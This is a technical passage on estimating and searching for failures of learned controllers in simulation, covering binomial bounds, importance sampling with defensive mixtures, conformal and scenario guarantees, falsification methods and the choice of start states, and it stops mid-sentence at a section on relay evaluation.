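Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound than necessary when counting crashes. After 299 clean runs, its upper bound on the failure rate is still 7.1%. It is useful for average costs because it works for any quantity with known limits, such as a cost between 0 and 1.

A tester who makes several claims at once needs more runs for each. GS and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error equally among all the conditions they test. With 15 conditions and 90% overall confidence, each condition is allowed a 0.67% chance of error, and showing that its failure rate is at most 1% takes 499 runs without a failure instead of 230. They also compare the upper confidence limit on the failure rate, rather than the observed rate, with their 5% threshold. They rejected one controller that failed 460 of 10,000 runs because its upper limit was 5.1%, although its observed rate was 4.6%.

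### When the bound holds

The starts must be independent draws. Suppose a tester takes 300 starts from ten recorded approaches to a junction, using 30 consecutive video frames from each. Neighbouring frames give nearly the same run, so the test provides little more information than ten runs would, and ten runs without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every run and draw a new start and new sensor and actuator noise.

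The estimate also assumes that starts in service come from the same distribution as the test starts. This is rarely exactly true, but the tester can bound the resulting error. If no kind of start is more than five times as common in service as in the test, the failure rate in service is at most five times the rate under the test distribution. There is no such bound if service includes starts that the test could never have drawn.

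Finally, the controller must stay the same. Retraining creates a new controller, so the count restarts at zero. Choosing between controllers by their test results causes a similar problem. If ten versions of a network each fail 1% of the time and each gets its own 299 runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one version will complete its runs without a failure. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) avoids this by fixing the controller first, then drawing starts that were not used in training or model selection.

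### Drawing more starts where failure is likely

Random draws are inefficient when failures are rare. A tester who draws 300 starts uniformly from the retrained car's viable starts has a 42% chance of seeing no failures. Estimating the car's failure rate to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 34,000 runs.

Most of those runs begin far from the viability boundary, where the car stops easily. A tester could instead draw starts only from the strip within 1 m above the boundary. The strip has an area of 30 and contains all the failing starts, so 24% of the runs fail. The strip makes up 30/2,437.5 of the viable area, and multiplying 24% by that fraction gives 0.29% again. With 300 runs, the typical error of this estimate is 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for uniform draws. Uniform draws would need about 32,000 runs to be as accurate.

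This is importance sampling. In general, let p(s) be the distribution the tester cares about and q(s) the one that supplies the starts. The tester gives each failure the weight w(s) = p(s)/q(s) and averages over all n runs:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(s_i)\,F_i$$

Here F_i is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If q makes a start twice as likely as p does, a failure from that start counts half. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repeated tests, as long as q gives some probability to every start that can occur under p and lead to a failure.

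A test confined to the strip meets this condition only if there are no failures elsewhere. Suppose the retrained network has a second fault that makes it ignore the obstacle whenever a run starts at 5 to 7 m/s with a gap of 40 to 45 m. These starts make up 0.41% of the viable starts and raise the true failure rate to 0.70%. A tester who samples only the strip will still report 0.29%, with a margin of error that shrinks as runs accumulate.

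A smooth distribution that covers every start can also work badly. If the tester draws gaps from a bell curve centred on the boundary with a standard deviation of 1 m, a start 5 m from the boundary is about 268,000 times less likely than one on it. A failure there gets about 268,000 times the weight of a failure on the boundary, so one such failure can determine the whole result. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

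Weights grow even faster when the tester alters the disturbances during a run as well as its start. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, write the probability of a run as the probability of its start times the probability of the disturbance at each step. The weight of a run is therefore also a product, with one ratio for the start and one for each step. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps multiplies the weight by almost 14,000.

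### Mixing in the original distribution

The usual repair is to draw some of the starts from the original distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed sampling from

$$q(s)=\lambda\,p(s)+(1-\lambda)\,q_0(s)$$

where q₀ concentrates on the suspected failures and λ is the share of runs that p supplies. Since q(s) is never less than λp(s), no weight can exceed 1/λ. Every start that can occur under p now has a chance of selection, so the estimate is unbiased even if q₀ misses some of the failures.

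For the car, suppose that half of the runs come from the strip and half from all viable starts. A failure in the strip then has a weight of 0.024 and a failure elsewhere has a weight of 2. This table shows the typical error after 3,000 runs, in percentage points, with and without the hidden pocket:

| Source of the starts | Error without the pocket | Average estimate with the pocket (truth 0.70%) | Error with the pocket |
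|---|---|---|---|
| All viable starts | 0.099 | 0.70% | 0.15 |
| Strip only | 0.010 | 0.29% | 0.41 |
| Half from each | 0.014 | 0.70% | 0.17 |

Without the pocket, the mixture is nearly as accurate as sampling only the strip. With it, the mixture is slightly less accurate than plain sampling, because only half of its runs can find the pocket. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) describes the general tradeoff, in which a mixture's variance can't be much higher than plain sampling's but may be much higher than the best specialised distribution's.

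An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in any one test. With 300 runs, sampling from the mixture misses the pocket in 54% of tests, and the tester then reports a failure rate of about 0.29% with no sign that anything was missed. With 3,000 runs, it misses the pocket in only about one test in 500.

Hesterberg generally uses a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with higher values when the tester has less confidence in q₀. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the method becomes plain sampling as λ approaches 1. When q₀ is learned from data, the error bound in *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) has one term that falls as the learned q₀ improves but rises as λ shrinks, and another that rises with λ. The best λ is therefore smaller when q₀ is learned more accurately.

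The mixture also limits the loss of precision in other estimates from the same runs, such as an average stopping distance measured alongside a crash rate. In one of Hesterberg's examples, with 40 draws from a bell curve, concentrating the draws on the upper 1% reduced the variance of the estimate of that 1% by a factor of about 37, but increased the variance of the estimated mean by a factor of over 1,400. With 10% of the draws taken from the original curve, the reduction for the rare event was still about 33-fold, and the variance of the estimated mean was only about four times that of plain sampling.

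### A guarantee for weighted runs

The binomial bound doesn't apply to weighted failures, since each run now contributes a weight instead of a 0 or a 1. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement and combine it with an automatic way to find the failure-prone starts. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a candidate set of safe starts from a simplified model.
2. Run the accurate simulator from selected starts and fit a Gaussian process that predicts which starts fail. Most of these runs begin where the prediction is uncertain and close to the boundary between passing and failing, and the rest begin at random.
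3. Enclose the predicted failures in a polytope (a shape with flat sides) and define the surrogate distribution as uniform inside it.
4. Draw N new starts, taking each from the surrogate with probability α and from the original distribution otherwise, and compute an upper limit on the failure rate.

Their α is the surrogate's share, so it corresponds to Hesterberg's 1 − λ, and the largest possible weight is W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

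$$\epsilon=\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

where Z̄ is the weighted failure rate and V̂ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The square-root term is small when the surrogate has found the failures. The last term is the price of a guarantee that holds for any finite number of runs, and it doesn't depend on how good the surrogate is.

That last term is large in short tests. Here are 95% limits for the retrained car without the pocket, assuming that each test finds the expected number of failures:

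| Runs | Plain sampling, Clopper–Pearson | Half from the strip, weighted bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.52% | 0.91% |
| 30,000 | 0.35% | 0.36% |
| 300,000 | 0.309% | 0.302% |

At 3,000 runs, the weighted estimate is about seven times as accurate as the plain one, but its guaranteed limit is worse. This is partly due to the particular inequality used, and a tighter one might help. But no formula can remove the problem entirely, because ruling out an unknown pocket of failures outside the strip still takes runs there. If such a pocket could hold 0.1% of the starts outside the strip, the tester needs about 3,000 runs there without a failure to exclude it.

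Dietrich and colleagues first applied the method to the car that follows another vehicle. They took its true collision rate to be 0.845%, which they had estimated separately from 100 million plain runs. Their upper limit approached this rate roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the binomial limit approached it in proportion to 1/√N and fluctuated more. The value of α made almost no difference. The faster convergence can't continue indefinitely, because a fixed mixture always leaves some variance. With enough runs, the square-root term dominates and the weighted limit also improves as 1/√N.

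The other test used a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to stay within a band of heights for 5 s. With α = 0.15, a million runs and a β of one in a million, the weighted limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit was 0.0143. The true rate was about 0.0137. The gain was small because failures weren't rare, and a million plain runs would contain about 13,700 of them. The surrogate also missed some failures because the Gaussian process's predictions were inaccurate.

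Even the small gain may be overstated. With these settings, the formula adds at least 0.0002 to the weighted failure rate, and it adds that little only if the surrogate matches the failures perfectly. A limit of 0.0138 would therefore require a weighted rate somewhat below the true one.

The comparisons also leave out the simulations used to find the failures. N counts only the runs in the last step, and Dietrich and colleagues don't report how many simulations they used to fit the Gaussian process. A fair comparison would give plain sampling the same number of extra runs. Those runs matter little beside a million, but they could cancel the advantage in a test of a few thousand. An earlier method, described in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023), also uses simulations to repeatedly refit a surrogate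 that finds failures and estimates their probability.

### Conformal and scenario guarantees

Conformal prediction uses information that a pass/fail result leaves out, namely how close each run came to failing. Suppose a tester records the smallest gap between the car and the obstacle in each of 99 independent runs. The gap in the next run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is smaller than all the others is at most 1%. This holds for any distribution of gaps.

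The 1% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the tester might have collected. About one set in 20 leaves the true chance above 3%, the same failure rate that the binomial bound allows after 99 clean runs. Conformal prediction therefore gives no more certainty than the binomial bound from the same runs, but it has the advantage of turning measurements into a threshold, such as a clearance that the next run will probably keep.

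*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies this to a monitor that warns of failure during a run. The researchers set the alarm threshold from successful runs only, which limits the chance of an alarm in a new successful run. The threshold gives no guarantee about how many failures the monitor misses, which usually matters more for safety.

The scenario approach applies when the tester uses the results to choose something, such as a safety margin. Suppose the retrained car fails in a few of 299 runs and the operator decides to require a larger gap. The tester picks the smallest margin m such that every failed run started with a gap of at most v²/16 + m. Although the tester chose m after seeing the failures, the approach still gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of viable starts have a gap larger than v²/16 + m and fail.

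The required number of runs depends on how many numbers the tester adjusts. If the tester chooses d numbers by solving a convex optimisation problem (one in which any local optimum is also the best overall), the test needs as many runs as a binomial test with d − 1 failures. A fixed margin takes 299 runs, a margin that also grows with speed takes 473, and one with three adjustable numbers takes 628. This gives a statistically valid way to shrink an operating region after a test. A tester who instead cuts a separate hole around every failure adjusts several numbers per failure and needs far more than 299 runs.

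### What a low average can hide

All these guarantees apply to the failure rate averaged over starts. After 299 runs without a failure, there may still be a region that contains almost 1% of the starts and where every run fails.

The town shuttle always crashes once it enters the part of its operating region where high speed, a short gap and a slippery road coincide. That part contains only about one start in 1,060, so a test with 299 uniform draws finds no crashes 75% of the time, and the tester can then correctly report a failure rate below 1%. But if the shuttle's route includes a badly drained bend where pedestrians often step out 20 m ahead, it may enter that part every wet morning.

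Estimating a separate failure rate for each stratum helps if the tester has thought to make a stratum for fast approaches on slippery roads. For a region nobody has thought of, random starts give only the 3/n limit on its size, and making that limit ten times smaller takes ten times as many runs.

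## Searching for starts that lead to failure

In a directed search, the tester uses the result of each run to help choose the next start, which random sampling doesn't do. If the original braking car starts at 30 m/s with a gap of 80 m and stops 5 m short of the obstacle, the tester can try a gap of 74 m next and get a collision. Engineers call this falsification, because one collision disproves the claim that the car never hits the obstacle.

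### Any failure, the most likely failure or many failures

The right search depends on what the tester wants to find. Suppose the retrained car, which fails in a narrow band of starts just above the viability boundary, also has the hidden fault in runs that start at 5 to 7 m/s with a gap of 40 to 45 m. A manager who only wants to know whether the car is ready for release can stop the search at the first collision.

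An operator may care more about the most likely failure. Sitorus and colleagues define this as the failing case with the highest probability. For start states alone, it is

$$s^* = \arg\max_s\; p(s) \quad\text{such that the run from } s \text{ fails}$$

In the invented pattern of town use, starts below 10 m/s are ten times as dense as starts above 20 m/s, so the most likely failures all begin below 10 m/s. Some come from the sliver and are bumps at about 1 m/s, while others come from the hidden fault and are collisions at up to 7 m/s. These failures are equally likely, so the tester also needs a measure of severity to tell them apart.

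The engineers who repair the car need the search to find many different failures, because 500 collisions from the sliver reveal only one of the two faults. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) criticises falsification methods for tending to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leaving the rest unexplored. Moss and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of failures, which also gives them individual failures and the most likely one.

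### A score for how close a run came to failing

If the tester records only pass or fail, all passing runs look the same, so the search has no guidance until it finds a failure by chance. Training rewards may not help either. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that every successful run earns the same reward in Cart Pole, a standard task in which a controller balances a pole on a cart.

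A robustness score measures how close a run came to breaking a requirement. The tester first writes the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. "The gap never reaches zero" becomes G(d > 0), where G means "always". The score is the smallest gap at any time in the run:

$$\rho = \min_{0\le t\le T} d(t)$$

The original braking car needs 75 m to stop from 30 m/s. Starting 80 m from the obstacle, it stops with 5 m to spare, so the score is 5. Starting 60 m away, it hits the obstacle. If the simulator lets the car pass through and keep braking, it stops 15 m beyond the obstacle and the score is −15. Every collision scores zero if the simulator stops at contact. A 2 s limit would end the 60 m run before the collision, with a score of 12.

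For this car, a start's score is d − v²/12. Its Hamilton–Jacobi value V, the best score any controller could achieve from that start, is d − v²/16. If the score is negative but V is positive, the failure is therefore avoidable.

Other requirements are scored in similar ways. The score for an "eventually" requirement is the largest value over time instead of the smallest, and the score for two requirements joined by "and" is the lower of their two scores. A vehicle that has to come within 10 feet of its goal before a deadline but gets no closer than 14 feet scores −4. When one requirement combines different units, the tester has to choose the scales carefully, since a margin of 1 m/s and a margin of 1 m are not equally serious.

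To find the most likely failure, the tester combines this score with the probability of the run. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* describes an objective to minimise that depends on the score for runs that don't fail and on the probability for runs that do. An objective that subtracts a multiple of the probability from the score for every run may be easier to optimise.

A score can guide a search toward a failure only if it changes as the starts get closer to that failure. At 6 m/s, the retrained car stops with almost 44 m to spare when the gap is 46 m, but does not respond to the obstacle and crashes when the gap is 44 m. The scores outside this pocket of failures give no indication that it exists. Outside the pocket, scores are lowest at high speeds and short gaps, so a search for low scores will probably concentrate there.

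*Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (Sayom and Garcia, 2025) gives an example from conventional software. A drone must release its parachute within a set time if its battery runs low in flight, but a programming error blocks the release above one altitude and below another. The requirement doesn't mention either altitude, so a score based on it can't show that the drone is getting close to one of them.

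### Four ways to choose the next start

*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes falsification as global optimisation, in which the tester looks for the lowest score over all possible inputs. Three of the methods below work this way. The fourth, coverage-guided search, looks for behaviour that earlier tests did not produce.

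| Method | How it chooses the next test | What it needs | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model of the score and tries a start where the model predicts a low score or is uncertain | A score that varies smoothly, and few variables | Many variables, or isolated pockets of failure |
| Evolutionary search | Keeps the lowest-scoring starts of each batch, then mixes and alters their values | A graded score and time for many runs | All runs score the same, or the batch gathers around one failure |
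| Reinforcement learning | Trains a second policy that earns a reward for causing failures | Control over disturbances during the run, and very many runs | Failures are too rare to earn a reward |
| Coverage-guided search | Alters earlier tests and keeps those that produce new behaviour | A measure of new behaviour | The measure keeps rising but no new failures appear |

Bayesian optimisation suits the braking car because the score is a smooth function of two variables, which a model can learn from a few runs. The method is most useful when each run takes a lot of time or computation. With more variables, the model needs more runs, and the Gaussian process for the 12-variable quadrotor missed some failures.

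In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) used evolutionary search to test driving software. In one scenario, a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, and the search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian set off. The search started with a batch of 20 scenarios and ran for three hours. It used a score, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian, to choose which scenarios to keep for the next batch.

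Reinforcement learning has little advantage if the tester chooses only the start, which is a single decision. It is more useful when an opponent acts throughout the run. Sitorus and colleagues trained a policy to steer several ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. They rewarded it for creating a risk of collision and discouraged abrupt turns that no real crew would make. The trained policy also worked in other encounters and against a different version of the collision-avoidance system, so testers can reuse it in several tests.

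*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 studies of coverage-guided testing, which often measures new behaviour by the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated. Testers who use this method assume that more coverage exposes more errors, but Guo and colleagues list the link between the two as an open question. For example, changing the colour of the sky in a driving test could activate many new neurons without revealing anything about how the car brakes.

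Lin and colleagues spread tests over the start states themselves, which doesn't require a score or access to the network. Their method, Prior Random Testing, works on one variable at a time and chooses the value farthest from existing tests. If there are tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next one goes at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, because 0.5 is only 0.2 away. The method favours the ends of each range, but the tester can shift that preference to wherever the task looks hardest. It found a first failure with less than half as many tests as random sampling.

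They also found that some failures formed blocks and others were isolated points. Guessing which starts are difficult helps find the blocks, but only spreading starts evenly helps find the isolated points. For the retrained car, a grid of 300 starts spaced 2 m/s and 5 m apart is certain to include a start in the hidden pocket of failures, which a search guided by the score could easily miss.

### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

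Uesato and colleagues introduced a way to search for failures when they are rare and the only signal is pass or fail. They trained a neural network to predict how likely the controller is to fail from a given start state. A good controller fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from its training, when it was weaker and failed more often. The network also took as input the stage of training and the amount of random variation in the controller's actions.

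To choose each test, they drew many starts from the usual distribution, picked the one with the highest predicted chance of failure and ran the controller from it. They repeated this until a run failed. This table shows the expected number of runs to the first failure, as the median and range over five controllers:

| Task | Random starts | Starts that failed in training | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
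| Simulated driving | 1,000 (200 to 2,700) | Found none | 5 (3 to 11) |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 (60,000 to 180,000) | 10,000 (9,000 to 220,000) | 33 (19 to 56) |

Random testing of the humanoid would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more runs than it took to train the controller. The search cut the expected time to find a fall from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

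Repeating starts that had led to failure in training was simpler, but it was much slower for the humanoid and found no failures in driving. A controller can learn to handle the exact starts it once failed on and still fail on similar ones. Choosing from more candidates per run reduced the number of runs needed to find a humanoid failure, from a median of 173 with 1,000 candidates to 33 with 10,000 and 11 with 100,000.

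The method assumes that weak and strong versions of a controller fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors:

$$f(s,\theta)=g(s)\,h(\theta)$$

Here g(s) describes how hard start s is, and h(θ) describes how failure-prone version θ of the controller is. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, the predictor gets examples of hard starts 1,000 times as often. Its estimate of h may be badly wrong, but this doesn't affect the search, because multiplying every prediction by the same number doesn't change their order.

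The braking car fits this pattern if an early version slowed at 4 m/s² and a later one at 6 m/s². The early version needed a longer gap to stop, v²/8, so it failed from every start where the later one fails. But if the hidden fault appeared only at the end of training, the predictor would have no basis for rating the starts that trigger it as dangerous.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, give some evidence on how far the assumption holds. They re-ran 4,547 recorded starts of a simulated parking task with the final controller. It passed from 71 starts that the training log listed as failures and failed from 20 listed as passes. The overall failure rate was 2.6% in the log and 1.4% in the re-run, which implies that the final controller passed from about 60% of the starts recorded as failures, and that about 30% of its own failures came from starts recorded as passes. Recorded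 failures are therefore useful starts to try, but the tester has to re-run each one before counting it as a failure of the final controller.

INDAGO, an earlier successor to Uesato's method, learns from the start and outcome of each training run, then searches for starts with a high predicted chance of failure. INDAGO-NEXUS adds a search for different kinds of failure. DreamTest learns from what happened during the training runs as well as from their starts and outcomes. It builds a model of how the system moves and how the controller acts, simulates several runs from each candidate start, and averages their predicted chances of failure. The tester then needs the real simulator only for the starts with the highest averages.

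With the same number of simulator runs, DreamTest found more new failures than the strongest earlier method, on average 29% more in parking, 22% more for a humanoid and 79% more for a self-driving car. Each figure compares the best combinations of predictor and search algorithm, so a tester who has to choose one in advance may gain less. The method also requires detailed training records, which an outside assessor may not have.

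### Following the gradient through the system

A tester can also work out which small change to the start would do the most harm. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, adapted a technique that researchers had developed to find small changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. They looked for the start that leaves the system farthest from its intended equilibrium after T steps. With the equilibrium at zero and x_T as the final state, the search maximises

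$$L(s)=\lVert x_T(s)\rVert^2$$

over all starts within a distance r of the equilibrium. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to the start increases L fastest. Each update moves the start to the point at distance r in that direction:

$$s_{k+1}=r\,\frac{\nabla L(s_k)}{\lVert\nabla L(s_k)\rVert}$$

A tester can get the gradient in two ways. If the equations of the system and the controller are known, a program can run the system forwards once and then apply the chain rule backwards through the steps. Otherwise, the tester changes one variable of the start state at a time and repeats the run, which takes n + 1 runs for n variables.

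This can work quickly, as it does for the earlier system with ẋ = −x + x³ and ẏ = −y + y³/16, which converges from every start with |x| < 1 and |y| < 4. A search that begins at x = y = 0.64, with r = 0.9 and runs of 1 s, moves next to (0.82, 0.36), (0.90, 0.07) and (0.90, 0.01), turning towards the nearest edge of the region. The system still converges from there, but it diverges from a start in the same direction once the tester raises r above 1.

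Havens and colleagues repeat the search with different values of r to find the largest distance at which the worst final state is still acceptably close to the equilibrium. A short run can make a good start look like a failure. For example, from x = 0.9 the state is still at about 0.6 after 1 s. After a very long run, though, every successful start ends so close to zero that the gradient almost vanishes.

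They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose controller uses the last two camera images, a total of 42,336 numbers. The start has only two variables, an angle and an angular speed, so each gradient takes three runs however large the images are. The estimated region was close to the true one. They also searched a simple system with 1,000 variables and no neural network in under four hours on a laptop. All these tests estimated gradients by repeating runs with altered starts, so they don't show how well the backward calculation works.

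The results also show that such a search can miss failures. For a pole on a cart, the estimated safe region included starts from which the controller fails. Havens and colleagues suggest that the finite run may have been misleading, or that the search may have stopped at a local maximum, where every small change to the start improves the outcome even though worse starts exist elsewhere. Restarting from several random points helps but does not guarantee finding them. A tester concerned with collisions would also need to replace the final distance with the smallest gap during the run, since a car can hit something on the way and still end up in the right place.

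### Checking a failure before acting on it

A search exploits any flaw in the test's description as easily as a flaw in the controller. If the tester only minimises the original braking car's score, d − v²/12, the search ends at 30 m/s with no gap, where the score is −75 and no controller could prevent a collision. If the tester allows only viable starts, the lowest score is −18.75, at 30 m/s with a gap of 56.25 m, where full braking would just have prevented a collision.

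Other starts are physically impossible. A search that varies a humanoid's joints freely may start it with an arm inside its chest. Uesato and colleagues took their starting poses from recorded runs of a separately trained controller, leaving out the first 10 s of each run and every run that ended in a fall. These poses were therefore reachable, and another controller had already stayed upright from them for the rest of its run. Xu and colleagues kept every joint value within 0.03 of a reference pose, which excludes most impossible poses but also most difficult ones.

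The failure may also come from the simulator. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same scenarios in a fast, simple simulator and a slower, more realistic one, and sometimes got different results. If a failure occurs only in the simple simulator, the search may waste time on a problem that doesn't exist. If a failure occurs only in the realistic one, a search in the simple simulator misses it, even though it may be real.

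Researchers trained a classifier to predict when a realistic simulator and another simulator would agree, and used the realistic one for the other scenarios. On average, this method found 2.1 times as many failures confirmed by the realistic simulator as a search that used only that simulator, and 1.6 times as many as a search with a learned failure predictor. Predicting whether two simulators agree may be easier than predicting how a whole driving system behaves. These failures were confirmed only in simulation, so some still need a test on real hardware.

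Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) used real drones to check the simulated results in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. They were testing software that switches between flight modes, not a learned controller, but the same checks apply. They sorted tests into passing, failing and invalid. A test is invalid if the intended conditions never arose. For example, a test of a switch to manual control during take-off is invalid if the drone has already finished taking off. Without the invalid category, that run would be counted as a pass or a failure even though it didn't test a switch during take-off.

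They then grouped similar failures and examined the most and least typical in each group. Further tests around these cases helped to find the cause. When a pilot took manual control during take-off, the drone failed in every run with a delay of up to 1 s, in 65% of runs with a delay of 1 to 5 s and in none with a longer delay. All the failures with a delay of 1 to 5 s occurred while the drone was still in its initial stabilised mode, so the apparent timing problem depended on the mode.

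Counting failing runs instead of causes can easily exaggerate what a search has found. Some searches start from known failures and return them, so Xu and colleagues counted only new ones. They also grouped the new failures by how the runs unfolded. No single number of groups is correct, so they tried every number from 2 to 40. DreamTest's failures covered the most groups for almost every number tried. This makes the comparison more convincing, but counting groups is still not the same as counting faults.

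### When the search finds nothing

Sitorus and colleagues write that a system is deemed safe if a finite search finds no failure or if its estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Only the second condition sets a limit on how often the system may fail. A search chooses starts based on earlier results and may never try some starts, so the binomial bound doesn't apply to it.

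Suppose engineers give the retrained car full braking at 8 m/s² but do not fix the hidden fault. A search for low scores concentrates on the viability boundary and can make 10,000 runs there without a collision. The car still fails from 0.41% of viable starts, so 10,000 uniform draws from those starts would produce about 41 collisions. A search can rule out failures only if the tester proves that the search found the lowest score, which is rarely possible for a neural network in a complex simulator.

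A successful search doesn't give a failure rate. The humanoid fell about once in 33 runs when the predictor chose the starts, but only about once in 110,000 when the starts were random. Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three by using the predictor for importance sampling, but this took about 15,000 runs. Estimating the rate takes more runs than finding one failure because the runs must cover every kind of start that fails.

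A tester who needs both to find failures and to estimate the failure rate should divide the runs in advance. With 3,000 runs, 2,000 might go to the search and 1,000 to random starts. If neither part finds a failure, the random starts support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, and the search runs don't lower that limit.

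## Choosing starts when the state space is too large to cover

A grid of 300 starts is enough to find the retrained car's hidden fault because the car's state has only two variables. A quadrotor's state has twelve, so ten values of each give 10¹² starts. A computer that simulated a million runs a second would run them all in about 12 days. For a humanoid robot with 67 state variables, ten values of each give 10⁶⁷ starts, and the same computer would need 10⁶¹ seconds, far longer than the universe's age of about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

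### What grows with the number of variables

With M values for each of n variables, a grid has Mⁿ points. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a textbook, notes that an arm with d joints usually has at least 2d state variables, because each joint has a speed as well as a position. With ten values per variable, adding one joint therefore multiplies the number of grid points by 100. Even ten values are few, since over a joint's range of 180° they lie 20° apart, and a robot may fall from an angle between two of them. The computation needed to find the viability kernel exactly grows in the same way, and *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) counted anything above five dimensions as "high" for such methods.

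A random test doesn't need more runs when the state has more variables. If 299 independent runs produce no failures, the binomial bound supports a failure rate below 1% for a humanoid just as it does for a car. But the tester still needs a distribution to draw start states from. For the car, a rectangle of speeds and gaps works well because almost any pair of values could occur on a road, but no distribution that simple works for the humanoid's 67 variables.

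### Why independent random values rarely work

Some variables constrain one another. *Contract2Reach* (2026) describes a quadrotor with 13 variables instead of 12 because it uses four numbers for the orientation. Their squares must add up to 1, so a tester who draws each number independently will almost always have to rescale them to get a valid orientation.

A humanoid's joint angles also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose its trunk is upright and the tester draws the hip, knee and ankle angles of each leg uniformly from ranges 60° wide, centred on values that leave the foot flat. The errors of the three joints add up, so a given foot is within 5° of flat in only 12% of draws, and both feet are in about 1.6%. These figures leave out the arms, the speeds and whether the feet are at the same height. If two parts of the body overlap, a simulator may force them apart hard enough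 to throw the robot.

Independent draws also produce extreme states. With 67 variables, about seven on average fall in the top or bottom 5% of their range, and fewer than one draw in 1,000 has none there. A robot in ordinary use rarely has seven joints or speeds near their limits at once.

Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, faced this problem when training a controller for Atalante, a leg exoskeleton that walks without crutches. They write that training starts would ideally cover every recoverable state, but nobody knows that set because it depends on what the best possible controller could do. Random sampling would produce many unrecoverable states, and some that end the run immediately. Instead, they used a conventional program to plan ordinary movements, including standing, turning, and walking at several speeds.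 They then picked random moments from these movements as starts and added noise.

These starts are feasible and close to balanced, which also makes them fairly easy. The difficulty came from pushes of up to 800 N, each lasting 0.4 s, which the simulator applied about every three seconds. A tester can also create starts by pushing the robot in one run and saving the state half a second later. The simulator computed that state from a feasible one, so its variables are consistent with each other, although the robot may already be unable to avoid falling.

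### Where usable starts come from

Most practical methods take starts from states that some system has already been in, or from small changes to them. The sources differ in what they leave out:

| Source | Why the starts are usable | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to a normal start | Nearly all are possible and recoverable | Everything far from the usual pose |
| The controller's own runs | The controller reaches these states itself | States that it avoids or that only a disturbance produces |
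| Recorded operation | The variables occurred together in reality | Situations that the operator avoided, and quantities that nobody recorded |
| Runs of other controllers | Another controller kept going from these states | States that none of those controllers visits |

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) is an early example of the first kind. It multiplied the start state of a simulated throwing arm by factors of up to 100. Controllers trained on 100 random seeds scored −49.7 from normal starts and −58.9 at the largest factor, while those trained on one seed scored −101 even from normal starts. Variety in training therefore mattered much more than the range of start states tested. Walking robots, which can fall over, turned out to be far more sensitive to their start states than the throwing arm.

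Recorded motions give a wider range of start states. *RoboDreamer* (2026) describes reference state initialisation, in which training runs of a humanoid begin at different moments of a recorded motion. The controller can then practise the end of a jump before it has learned to take off. A tester can use the same method to start a run in mid-air.

Recordings can be mixed with constructed poses to fill known gaps. *ROOF* (2026) trains a humanoid to get up under a low ceiling. For the lowest starting postures, 75% of the states come from recorded human get-up movements, adapted to the robot, and 25% are altered versions of poses in which the robot lies on its back, front or either side. The training program samples each posture group separately, rejects invalid states and sets all speeds to zero. Zero speed is reasonable for a robot that has been lying still, but a test of falls would need starts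 with motion, because a robot that has just hit the floor is still moving.

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used runs by an earlier version of the controller only to establish which rooms were reachable. The controller had to follow instructions, such as picking up a key, in a simulated set of rooms. The earlier version made 100 runs in each layout. The researchers then started the retrained version at ten random positions in every room those runs had entered, so the exact positions could be ones the earlier runs had never visited.

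### Taking over from another controller

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, made such starts into a systematic test called relay evaluation. One trained controller, or agent, runs for a while, and another then takes over the same robot in whatever state it is in. The test works as follows:

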